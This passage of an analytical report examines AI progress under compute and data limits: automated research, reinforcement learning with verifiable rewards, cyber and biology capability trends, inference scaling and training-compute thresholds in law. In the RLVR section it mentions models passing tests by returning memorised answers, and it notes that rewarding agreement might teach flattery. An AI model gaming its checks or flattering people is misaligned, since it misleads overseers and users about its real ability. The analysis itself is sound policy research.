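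Whitfill, Snodin and Becker leave research labour out of their main model. When they add human staff, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so the staff make little difference. In that calculation OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year, but AI systems that do research could increase research labour much faster.

In the version of their formula that includes staff, if compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour has to grow about 6.7-fold a year, instead of 1.6-fold, to keep time horizons on their old path. AI might supply that much labour growth for a while. But the formula assumes that enough labour can always make up for scarce compute, which is the point in dispute.

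AI is taking over more of the work, according to the companies' own figures. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Its own models made these ratings. At OpenAI, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own doubled between March and October. Neither company's figures measure how much this sped up progress in algorithms. If an agent writes an experiment's code in an hour instead of a day, but the experiment then runs on thousands of chips for a week, the project takes only slightly less time.

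Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate how strong the effect would have to be for progress to speed up with no growth in compute or human labour. Better algorithms affect later progress directly, usually by making the next improvement harder to find. They also make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find further improvements. Progress accelerates on its own if

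direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of AI capability on research) > 1.

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% change in its cause. In their rough calibration, this requires each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index to raise research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, based on company reports of how much AI helps engineers. They think the figure is rising.

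A 9% productivity gain per index point would still soften a stall considerably. At 14 points a year, it compounds to a 3.3-fold yearly gain in research productivity, compared with about sevenfold at the 15% threshold. If that gain counts as extra labour, it and staff growth together would increase research labour about 5.3-fold a year, not far below the 6.7-fold needed to offset the slowdown. But the gain would shrink as the index rose more slowly, and the productivity engineers report may not carry over to discovering new methods.

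The main reason to expect a lack of compute to limit progress anyway is that researchers must test their ideas at large scale. An engineer who helped train GPT-4.5, quoted by Epoch AI, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated how easily AI companies can replace research compute with labour. In its basic model, the two are good substitutes. In a version where experiments must grow along with frontier models, labour can barely replace compute, and a million extra AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips. The paper's data on companies' compute and wages are too limited to determine which result is right.

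AI systems that do research also need chips to run on, so when power or chips are short, each one a company adds takes compute from experiments or customers. One model of automated research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), examines when AI labour can replace human labour but by design leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a lack of data would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it.

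Ho thinks compute will probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in efficiency within a year. Automated researchers might find methods that humans have missed, or build better training tasks without larger runs. On the present evidence, they would probably soften a compute stall but not fully offset it. They are least likely to help in an investment bust, when companies have less money to run them.

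### How a fixed ability spreads

If the frontier stops advancing but efficiency keeps improving, the most capable systems get no more dangerous, but more groups become able to build systems that match them. The next table starts from the $330 million it would cost, at market prices, to rent the compute for a training run the size of Grok 4's. It shows how long the same ability would take to become affordable at different rates of efficiency gain, if the price of compute stayed the same.

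| Fall in compute needed, per year | Years until it costs $10 million | Years until it costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 20-fold | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | 0.9 | 1.4 |

The catch-up rates in the lower rows apply to a group that can distil an existing model. A group working alone may do worse than the top row, because Gundlach and colleagues find that developers with little compute have gained much less from new algorithms than large companies have. The costs exclude staff, data and failed attempts. Frontier companies could slow the spread by limiting who can collect large numbers of answers from their models, though this gets harder once several companies sell access to equally good models.

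Most people who want such an ability would not have to train a model, because they could wait until one well-funded follower published its model's parameters. The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to matching o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, within months and with less training compute, and released its model with open weights. Ho attributes the short gap to the general speed of efficiency gains, and perhaps to distillation. A criminal group with far less money and expertise than DeepSeek could download the model once it was released.

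While the leading models keep improving, a lag of several months gives defenders some protection. By the time an open-weight model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies with access to the leading models have had months to find and fix such flaws, and are already using better models. In a stall, the followers catch up, and attackers and defenders have equally capable systems. Defenders would then depend on what they had fixed during those months, and on protections that don't require better AI, such as screening orders for dangerous DNA.

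Regulators who only watched large training runs would find it hard to follow the spread of dangerous abilities. Suppose a law covers runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and a dangerous ability takes 5×10²⁶ FLOP to train today. With efficiency improving sixfold a year, a developer could reach the same ability a year later with about 8×10²⁵ FLOP, and the law would no longer apply.

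## Reinforcement learning and dangerous skills that a computer can check

A developer who runs short of human text can keep improving a model by training it on tasks whose answers a program can check. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), works best in mathematics and programming. A program can also check many of the skills used in a cyberattack, so a text shortage could slow a model's gains in general knowledge while its ability to carry out cyberattacks kept improving. How much that ability could improve depends on whether RLVR gives models new abilities or only makes them more reliable at what they could already do, and on how much compute the training takes.

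### One coding task, step by step

Suppose the task is to write a function that takes a list of meetings and returns the largest number that overlap at any moment. The developer has prepared ten test lists with known answers. One round of training then goes like this:

1. The model writes 16 separate attempts. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program runs every attempt on the ten lists.
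3. An attempt that gets all ten right earns a reward of 1, and any other attempt earns 0. Say that 4 of the 16 pass.
4. The training program subtracts the average reward, here 0.25, from each attempt's reward. Passing attempts end up with +0.75 and failing ones with −0.25.
5. An algorithm adjusts the parameters so that the tokens in the passing attempts become more likely and those in the failing attempts less likely.

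The model then trains on other tasks, and when it returns to this one, perhaps 6 of its 16 attempts will pass. Nobody has to show it a correct solution. But the reward applies to the whole attempt, so it also reinforces faulty reasoning that happens to produce working code. A model can also pass by recognising the test lists and returning stored answers, so developers need tests that are hard to cheat.

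If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0, every attempt scores 0 in step 4, and the model learns nothing. A model that solves a task once in 1,000 attempts has a chance of only

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

of a success in any round. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) blames this for plain RLVR getting stuck, because the problems just beyond a model's reach are the ones that give it nothing to learn from. One remedy is a curriculum, which leads up to the hard problems through easier ones.

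### Tasks in place of text

RLVR needs very little human writing. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two mid-sized models on 48,000 mathematics problems. In each of 200 steps, a model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems, for a total of 1.6 million attempts, or about 34 per problem. If every attempt had run to the maximum length, the model would have written 27 billion tokens. If a typical problem takes 100 tokens to state, the human-written problems contained about 5 million tokens.

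Reinforcement learning gets around a shortage of training data by using more compute, so it doesn't help when chips or money are short. It also needs a steady supply of tasks at the right difficulty. For programming, developers can make these tasks automatically, for instance by deleting a function from working software and keeping the tests that its replacement has to pass.

Pretraining still affects reinforcement learning, though. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this in chess, where they could control everything a model had read. They pretrained small models on records of human games, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with a single correct line of play. Models that had seen more games improved faster in the second stage, and the rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. They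 found the same pattern in a one-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text. If it also holds for frontier models, a text shortage would slow reinforcement learning too, but only mildly, because a logarithm changes slowly.

### Does RLVR create abilities or bring them out?

The best-known evidence that RLVR creates nothing new comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Most comparisons let each model answer once, and the trained model wins. Yue and colleagues let the original and the trained model try each problem many times, and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. A model that succeeds with probability p on each attempt solves the problem within k attempts with probability

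1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Two invented problems show how this can reverse the ranking:

| | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model far more reliable on A, but it has lost a rare way of solving B.

The real models behaved similarly. The trained ones did better with a few attempts, but the originals overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's rare successes on a set of school mathematics problems and found at least one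 sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems. The originals also overtook the trained models on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing. Unlike reinforcement learning, distillation from a stronger model did let a model solve problems it couldn't solve before.

The researchers tested fairly small open models with published training methods. They left open whether much longer training would change the result, and suggested that models may need tasks with many rounds of interaction to discover anything new.

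Some later experiments support their conclusion. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 problems that a small model answered correctly only after training, and the original model solved each of them within 64 attempts. In a training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model's score rose by 2.1 percentage points when it had one attempt at each problem, but fell by 3.4 points when it had 64.

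Other studies found new abilities. One of the models that Cheng and colleagues trained on mathematics got better at BoxNet, a puzzle the original model rarely solved. With 1,024 attempts per problem, its score rose from 34% to 51%, although the same training lowered its 1,024-attempt score on a mathematics competition. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found gains and losses within a single run. The model became able to solve some problems it had previously failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number as training went on. A fall in the total number of problems solved can therefore hide real gains, which weakens the case for concluding from Yue's result that RLVR teaches nothing.

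*KARL* (2026) reports that an agent trained to search for information scored higher with two attempts than the original model did with sixteen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the original models in Yue's tests often needed far more than sixteen attempts to match the trained ones.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what RLVR can teach depends on what the original model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, RLVR makes them common. If it has every component skill but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination, provided that a few attempts succeed. If it lacks a component skill, it probably needs other training before RLVR can help. Qu experimented with three small models, and some could carry out every component reliably but still failed to improve because they never produced a complete solution. A modest number of worked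 examples was enough to start learning. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, similarly concludes that new behaviour may appear near the edge of what a model can already do. This view fits the conflicting results better than either extreme.

Whether RLVR teaches models new skills or only makes them more reliable matters less for long cyberattacks, because a small gain in reliability on each step greatly raises the success rate on a long task. Even the sceptics agree that RLVR makes models more reliable, so it could make them far better at such attacks without adding any new skills.

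The dispute matters more for how long progress can last once developers run out of new training text. If RLVR only brings out what pretraining supplied, skills that a computer can check should level off some time after pretraining does. Developers could delay this by adding a model's verified solutions to the pretraining text of the next one. Solutions that were rare would become common, and the next model might find harder ones. Such a cycle seems plausible in mathematics and programming, but it could also stop producing gains after a few rounds.

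### The price of further gains

Ord thinks reinforcement learning is a very inefficient way to turn compute into ability. In October 2025 he used OpenAI's published charts to estimate the returns. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. One reason, he thinks, is that the model learns so little from each attempt. In pretraining it learns from every token, whereas in RLVR it gets a single pass or fail for an attempt thousands of tokens long.

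Early gains cost little because developers started with almost no reinforcement learning. The next table shows how the total cost changes as they multiply the amount of reinforcement learning by ten.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | – |
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1-fold |
| 100% | 2 | 1.8-fold |
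| 1,000% | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 10,000% | 101 | 9.2-fold |

Ord thinks Grok 4 had reached the third row by July 2025, with other developers not far behind. The next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would multiply the total training cost by 5.5, and each one after that would multiply it by nearly ten. He calculates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which nobody could afford. That estimate is uncertain because it relies on several rough conversions between kinds of compute, and because OpenAI had removed the figures from the compute axis of the o1 chart.

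Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns directly, in experiments that used over 400,000 hours of chip time. They found that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

gain = (ceiling − starting score) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount that delivers half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. B was about 2 in the paper's best recipe, so a run gets 10% of the possible gain at a third of M, 90% at three times M and 99% at ten times M. Beyond that, more compute on the same model and tasks adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000 chip-hour run closely matched the second half.

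Changes to the training setup can raise the ceiling. In one test, doing part of the arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61%, although the change mattered much less once other improvements were in place. Letting the model write longer answers also raised it. A larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute. The results from Khatri and colleagues support Ord on what happens when a developer adds compute to a fixed setup, but they also count against treating OpenAI's early rate of improvement per unit of compute as permanent.

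It is hard to tell from early results how near the ceiling is. When Cheng and colleagues extended two runs from 200 steps to 350, performance kept rising with the logarithm of compute in the run with only mathematics problems, but flattened out in the run that also included programming.

Results from 2026 show that reinforcement learning still improves models, but not how much compute the improvement takes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports steady gains each time the number of training steps is multiplied, both with one attempt and with sixteen, and improvement on tasks left out of training. It gives no compute figures. Frontier models kept improving at about the usual pace on Epoch AI's index, so reinforcement learning has not obviously stopped producing gains. But better pretraining and longer reasoning also contributed, and Ord had allowed for one more jump before the gains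 that take little compute ended.

### Which skills have a cheap check

RLVR favours skills where a developer can check each attempt quickly and reliably. The times in this table are rough.

| Skill | How to check an attempt | Time per check | Main weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and programming | Compare the answer, verify the proof or run the tests | Seconds to minutes | Bad reasoning can give a right answer |
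| Finding and using software flaws | See whether the program crashes or a planted file gets out | Minutes to hours | It may not show whether a defender would notice |
| Laboratory biology | Do the experiment | Days to months | Experiments are costly and can fail for other reasons |
| Persuasion | Ask people for their views before and after | Minutes to weeks | People's answers vary and may not last |
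| Strategy | Wait for the outcome | Months to years | Each situation happens once and has many causes |

The differences add up over a training run. A thousand processors that take a second per check could judge Cheng's 1.6 million attempts in under half an hour, while a thousand laboratories that take a week per experiment would need 31 years. Persuasion is quicker to test than biology but ranks lower here because the results are less reliable. A person may say they agree just to end the conversation.

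A skill can move up the table if someone builds a good simulation. Strategy is easy to check in chess or Go, where the rules decide who has won, and the program AlphaZero became superhuman at both by playing against itself. In biology, software that predicts how a molecule will behave can replace some experiments, but training against a predictor also rewards answers that the predictor wrongly rates highly.

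### Cyberattack

Breaking into computers is a dangerous skill, and success at it is unusually easy to check. A developer can set up a simulated network, hide a file in it and reward the model for getting the file out. A program can also check for intermediate steps, such as stealing a password or taking control of another machine, so the model can learn from attacks that only partly succeed. The developer can run this training on its own computers, as often as its compute allows. Training a model on ordinary programming also improves some of the same skills, even if the developer never trains it on break-in tasks.

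The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates that the length of the cyber tasks leading models can complete has been doubling every few months. The results from spring 2026 were above its earlier trend. One of its tests is a simulated network that takes 32 steps to break into. The best result was 3 completed runs out of 10 in April 2026 and 6 out of 10 in May.

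With so few runs, the improvement between the two months could be luck. A rise at least this large would occur about 18% of the time even if the true success rate had stayed the same. The fact that a model finished the sequence at all is more informative than the improvement. If every step were equally hard and one mistake ended the run, finishing 3 runs in 10 would require about 96% reliability per step, and finishing 6 in 10 would require about 98%. A real network might have alert defenders who could stop an attack that succeeds in a simulation.

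AI has also improved quickly at mathematics, a harmless skill that a computer can check. On the most difficult tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems with answers that a program can check, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in between, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Because developers publish little about their training, we can't be sure that RLVR caused this rise or the one in cyber skills. But both are what we would expect if checkable skills can improve quickly while growth in pretraining slows.

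If scaling hit a data wall, cyber skills would probably be among the last to stop improving. Defenders would benefit from the same training, because a program can check a repair by running the attack again and then testing whether the software still works. But defenders would still have to install the repair on every affected machine, and an attacker needs only one that they missed.

### Biology

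Laboratory work is much harder to practise this way. A model can learn to answer written questions about an experiment on living cells, and a program can mark the answers, but the program can't check whether a beginner following the model's advice would keep the cells alive.

The best evidence on beginners comes from a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. Of the roughly 77 participants with access to AI models, four (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of the roughly 76 who had only the internet. The trial found no sign of a large benefit, but it had far too few successes to rule out a modest one. It used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence about how much the models of 2026 help, and no comparable trial seems to have tested those.

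Automated laboratories could make a model's advice easier to check by running many more experiments without staff, but cells would still take days to grow.

### Persuasion

Persuasion is the main difficulty for the idea that checkable skills are the ones that advance, because AI has become good at it even though no program can check whether an argument has changed someone's mind. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that AI-written content could already match human writing in experiments on influence. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI did better than champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

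Pretraining probably supplies much of a model's skill at persuasion, because the web is full of people trying to convince one another. A model can also recall more relevant facts than any canvasser and never gets tired or annoyed. So a skill can become dangerous, or even exceed that of human experts, without being easy for a computer to check. Ease of checking is a better guide to which skills will keep improving once pretraining slows than to which will become dangerous.

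Persuasion can be trained even when a computer can't check it, because people can act as the verifier. At $5 each, 1.6 million conversations would cost $8 million, which a large developer could easily afford. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues, and a company could learn from their reactions for almost nothing. The signal would be noisy, and rewarding a model for agreement might teach it to flatter. Still, persuasion could keep improving in a data wall if a company chose to train for it, whereas the pace of laboratory work would hold biology back regardless.

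### Whether the skill carries over

Training on problems a computer can check would matter far more if practice at mathematics also made models better planners, scientists or strategists, but the evidence for this is mixed. Cheng and colleagues trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many tests of other subjects, one improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not help in every area.

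Their explanation for this is that training makes the model more likely to choose the approaches that work on the practice problems, even in other subjects. This improves its performance on tasks that need those approaches and worsens it on tasks that need different ones. In a comparison of answers to 240 questions, the trained Qwen model used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24 for the original. About 13% of its answers took an approach that the original had not used in 16 attempts at the same question. Some of those approaches may not be new, since an approach that the original uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

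Meta's gains on unseen tasks are more encouraging, but the company does not show that they extend to work that no program can check. Bengio and colleagues describe systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad but still struggled to count objects in an image or recover from basic errors in longer tasks. The risks of such uneven systems depend on which abilities lag, and mathematics scores are a poor guide to that. Cheng and colleagues predicted mathematics scores fairly well up to twice the compute used to fit their curves, but their predictions for programming and planning were much less reliable.

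## Spending more compute on each answer instead of on training

A developer who can't improve a model by training it further can still get better answers by using more compute each time the model runs. This takes no new training text, and the developer can save the extra compute for the questions that matter most. But someone has to pay for that compute with every answer, whereas a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users.

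The compute spent on an answer is small compared with the compute used in training. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, found that a single step of inference takes roughly the square root of the FLOP used in training. For a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, that is about 10¹³ FLOP per token, so writing a billion tokens on one problem would use a ten-thousandth of its training compute.

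### Longer reasoning, more attempts, more agents

The simplest method is to let the model reason for longer before it answers, which gives it a chance to catch its own mistakes. This helps most with work that people do slowly and methodically, and does little for questions that depend on knowing one fact.

Another method is to run the model many times and keep the best result, which works well if a program can recognise a correct answer. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success in 3,000. Without such a program, the developer might take the most common answer, but if the model usually makes the same mistake, this makes it give the wrong answer more consistently.

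Several copies of a model can also work together as agents. One might divide a task among the others or check another's output for errors. This can save time on work that splits cleanly into parts, but the copies have the same blind spots and use some of their compute to read one another's messages.

### What ten times more inference is worth

Villalobos and Atkinson compared five techniques for trading training compute against inference compute. The last column of the table applies their estimates to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP.

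| Task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved | Performs like a model trained with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10- to 100-fold | about 10-fold | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or work that splits into parts | 100- to 1,000-fold | about 100-fold | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Tasks with a cheap check and many attempts | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP |

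They had seen the exchange in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on their work for a simpler rule: ten times more inference improves performance about as much as 3 to 10 times more pretraining, and the gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude. An earlier version of his argument, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), counts each order of magnitude of inference as 0.7 of an order of magnitude of pretraining, which makes ten times more inference equivalent to about 5 times more pretraining (10^0.7).

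The rule has held up fairly well. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, which matches the rule's 0.7 because 1/1.4 is about 0.7. But the estimate comes from one science benchmark, where the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens to match a score that the others reached with 111,300. That is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4. Counting tokens also overstates the extra compute, because a model with less training is usually smaller and uses less compute per token. Under Hoffmann's recipe it would have about a third of the parameters, so 14 times the tokens would take only 4.5 times the compute.

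The average hides large differences between tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with about nine times the compute of the other. On a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained five times as much from each further increase in tokens, while on an easier test the smaller one gained more. On the hardest tasks, extra inference is therefore a poor substitute for training. In every half-year of data, scores also levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens, although that number generally rose over time. The data leave out repeated attempts with selection, the method with the widest range in the table.

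Under the 0.7 rule, using 100 times more inference compute is equivalent to using about 25 times more pretraining compute. Frontier training compute grows four- to fivefold a year, so this equals about two years of growth.

### Sixty-eight open problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a good test of what models can do with extra inference compute. It uses 68 problems posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, also a mathematician, chose ones that nobody had solved by August 2026 and that he considered both difficult and important. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. Each model got one attempt per problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours.

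Of five models, only a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, one for $218 in 15 hours and the other for $247 in 16 hours.

The score in the same run also depended on the spending limit. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so their software charged it at about half the real rate. Attempts that ran out of money had actually spent $545–572. Astra also solved a third problem for $405, but they left that solution out of the score. In this run, a limit of $200 would have given a score of zero, and a limit of about $550 would have given a score of three.

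Epoch AI then tried again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Astra solved five of the problems at least once, and the total cost was over $220,000.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | – |

Spending eleven times as much as the standard run, which cost roughly $20,000, produced two and a half times as many solutions. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, Astra solved two of the problems every time and never solved 56 of them. Repeated attempts made a difference only for the three it solved some of the time, which suggests that a better model would help more than further attempts.

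A solution costs far more if failed attempts are counted. The cheapest solutions to the five problems cost less than $1,600 in total, under 1% of the bill. OpenAI said in a statement, quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, that the tokens needed to solve ten other open problems would cost roughly $2,000. The statement doesn't make clear whether this includes failed attempts, which customers also have to pay for if they can't tell in advance which problems the model will solve. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost at about $10,000 per solution in the standard run, which is still cheap for a result that could appear in a leading journal.

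Part of the cost comes from checking the proofs. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Astra may have found arguments that it lacked the budget to write out in Lean. Astra could also delegate work to other agents, but Adamczewski and Bloom report that this set-up, together with a library of research papers, had made no difference on a related benchmark.

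By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs that month. It is unclear how much of this progress came from better models and how much from larger budgets.

### If the compute goes to customers

Ord argues that the consequences depend on what companies use the extra inference for. If training stays at roughly its present level and companies use a hundred times more compute on each customer's task, the chips that trained a model can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the day it is ready. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33–171 million frontier-model agents at once. If each task took a hundred times the compute, those agents would do the work of only 330,000 to 1.7 million.

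The first AI systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimates that for the longest tasks frontier models succeed at half the time, using the model costs about 3% of what a person would. Spending a hundred times as much on each task would make the AI three times as expensive as the person. Researchers and governments could then study the system before companies had any reason to use it widely.

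A stolen copy of the model would be worth less too. The thief would avoid the cost of training but would still have to pay for inference, which would now be most of the total cost for anyone running the model at scale. Open-weight models would also spread dangerous abilities less, because few of the people who downloaded them could afford the inference needed to use their full abilities.

Ord points out an important exception. Someone seeking information for a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few answers and could pay a great deal for each. If a hundredfold increase in inference raises the cost of an answer from $5 to $500, ten answers cost $5,000. The extra inference would bring more models up to the level this person needs, including older and smaller ones that nobody guards closely.

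A few expensive answers are useful only to someone who can tell whether they are right. Checking answers is much harder in biology than in software, where an attacker can pay for thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. The spending also helps an attacker who would accept a flaw in any widely used program much more than one who needs a particular flaw. Similarly, Epoch AI's spending produced solutions to five problems, but someone who cared only about one of the other 56 would have got nothing.

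### What training-compute thresholds miss

Extra inference also weakens laws that identify dangerous models by their training compute. According to Ord, the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in California's law. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds, could perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times more inference.

That example is probably too generous. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that such a large gain is possible only where answers are easy to check, and that even there it takes at least 100,000 times more inference. On most tasks the model would get to about 10²⁵. Ord also softened his claim, from inference scaling "breaking" the thresholds in February 2025 to complicating them in October. Companies can use extra inference on their largest models too, so the most capable systems will probably still be above the threshold.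 The law misses the next most capable models, and better algorithms will keep adding to their number.

Lawmakers could set a second, lower threshold for models trained to reason at length, though this would make the rules more complicated. They could also rely on tests of what a model can do with a large inference budget. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice already requires developers to account for inference compute, and that the EU, unlike California under its present law, can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities. Choosing the budget would be difficult. A tester who stopped every attempt in Epoch AI's standard run at $200 would have concluded that Astra couldn't solve any of the Erdős problems, but in other attempts Astra solved two of them for less than that.

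### If the compute stays in the laboratory

A developer can instead use the extra inference to make better synthetic text, such as checked proofs and programs, for the next pretraining run. This could restart the growth of pretraining after a data wall. Ord thinks that a repeated version could produce faster progress:

1. Give a model much more inference compute than usual, so that its answers are better than it could normally produce.
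2. Train a new model to give answers of that quality directly, without the long reasoning.
3. Give the new model the same large amount of inference compute, which should produce better answers still, and train another model on those.

DeepMind used this loop in 2017 to build AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go. In each round the program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible continuations before every move. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen and the winner of each game. Within 72 hours the program could win 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It kept improving for 40 days, or about 1,160 rounds.

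Even then, the network had not learned everything the search could do. The finished program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it, compared with 3,739 for the version that beat Lee. The network alone played like a professional, but it needed extra inference compute for search on every move to be better than any human.

One round for a language model would take a lot of compute, nearly all of it for writing the data. Suppose a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 100 tokens of reasoning for each token that the developer keeps, and the developer wants a trillion tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token written, that takes

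2 × (2×10¹¹) × 100 × 10¹² = 4×10²⁵ FLOP.

Training a model of the same size on the result takes only about 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten rounds would use somewhat less compute than Grok 4's training run, if the developer didn't have to discard much of the data.

The loop could fail on tasks that lack a clear result to learn from, such as the winner of a game of Go. Longer work on a business plan or a scientific hypothesis may make the answer more elaborate without making it more correct, and errors can then build up from one model to the next, as with other synthetic text. Ord thinks the process might work only in areas like mathematics and programming.

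Small models may also be unable to learn what the longer reasoning produces. Ruiloba Portilla cites evidence that below a certain size, a model can't learn rare and complex tasks however much data it gets. The developer would then need a bigger model in each round, which would raise the cost. A language model's rounds could also take much longer than AlphaGo Zero's, which took about 50 minutes each. At a week each, 1,160 rounds would take 22 years, so a language model would have to gain far more from every round.

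As of October 2025, Ord had seen no laboratory succeed with the loop for language models, and he took this as a reason for doubt. Ruiloba Portilla finds that conditions have since improved, because the cost of running a fixed set of benchmarks at a given score has been falling about 73-fold a year. That figure is a median and very uncertain. A weighted average of the same data gives about 32,000-fold, or 27-fold without one outlying score level. Cheaper reasoning makes the loop more affordable, but it doesn't show that the loop works or that anyone is running it.

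If the loop did work, outsiders might not notice. Ord reads the EU's AI Act as counting the loop's compute towards the threshold, but imposing duties only when a company puts the model on the European market. The public could see a year of disappointing releases and conclude that AI had stalled while a company's internal models kept improving. Ord recommends that governments require companies to disclose what their best systems can do and how they plan to improve them in the near future.

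### How long answers stay expensive

The main objection to the first half of Ord's argument is that the high price won't last. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. For example, one model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on a set of hard mathematics problems in April 2025. Eight months later, another reached the same score with about 5 million. The second model's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold, equivalent to fivefold a year.

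At those rates, falling prices would cancel a hundredfold increase in cost in two to three years. A job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500–2,000 two years later. The limited number of copies, the high price of the first human-level systems and the low value of stolen weights would then be brief advantages. Epoch AI adds that the fall in prices may slow, because cheap models are often distilled from larger ones and tend to do better on benchmarks than in real use.

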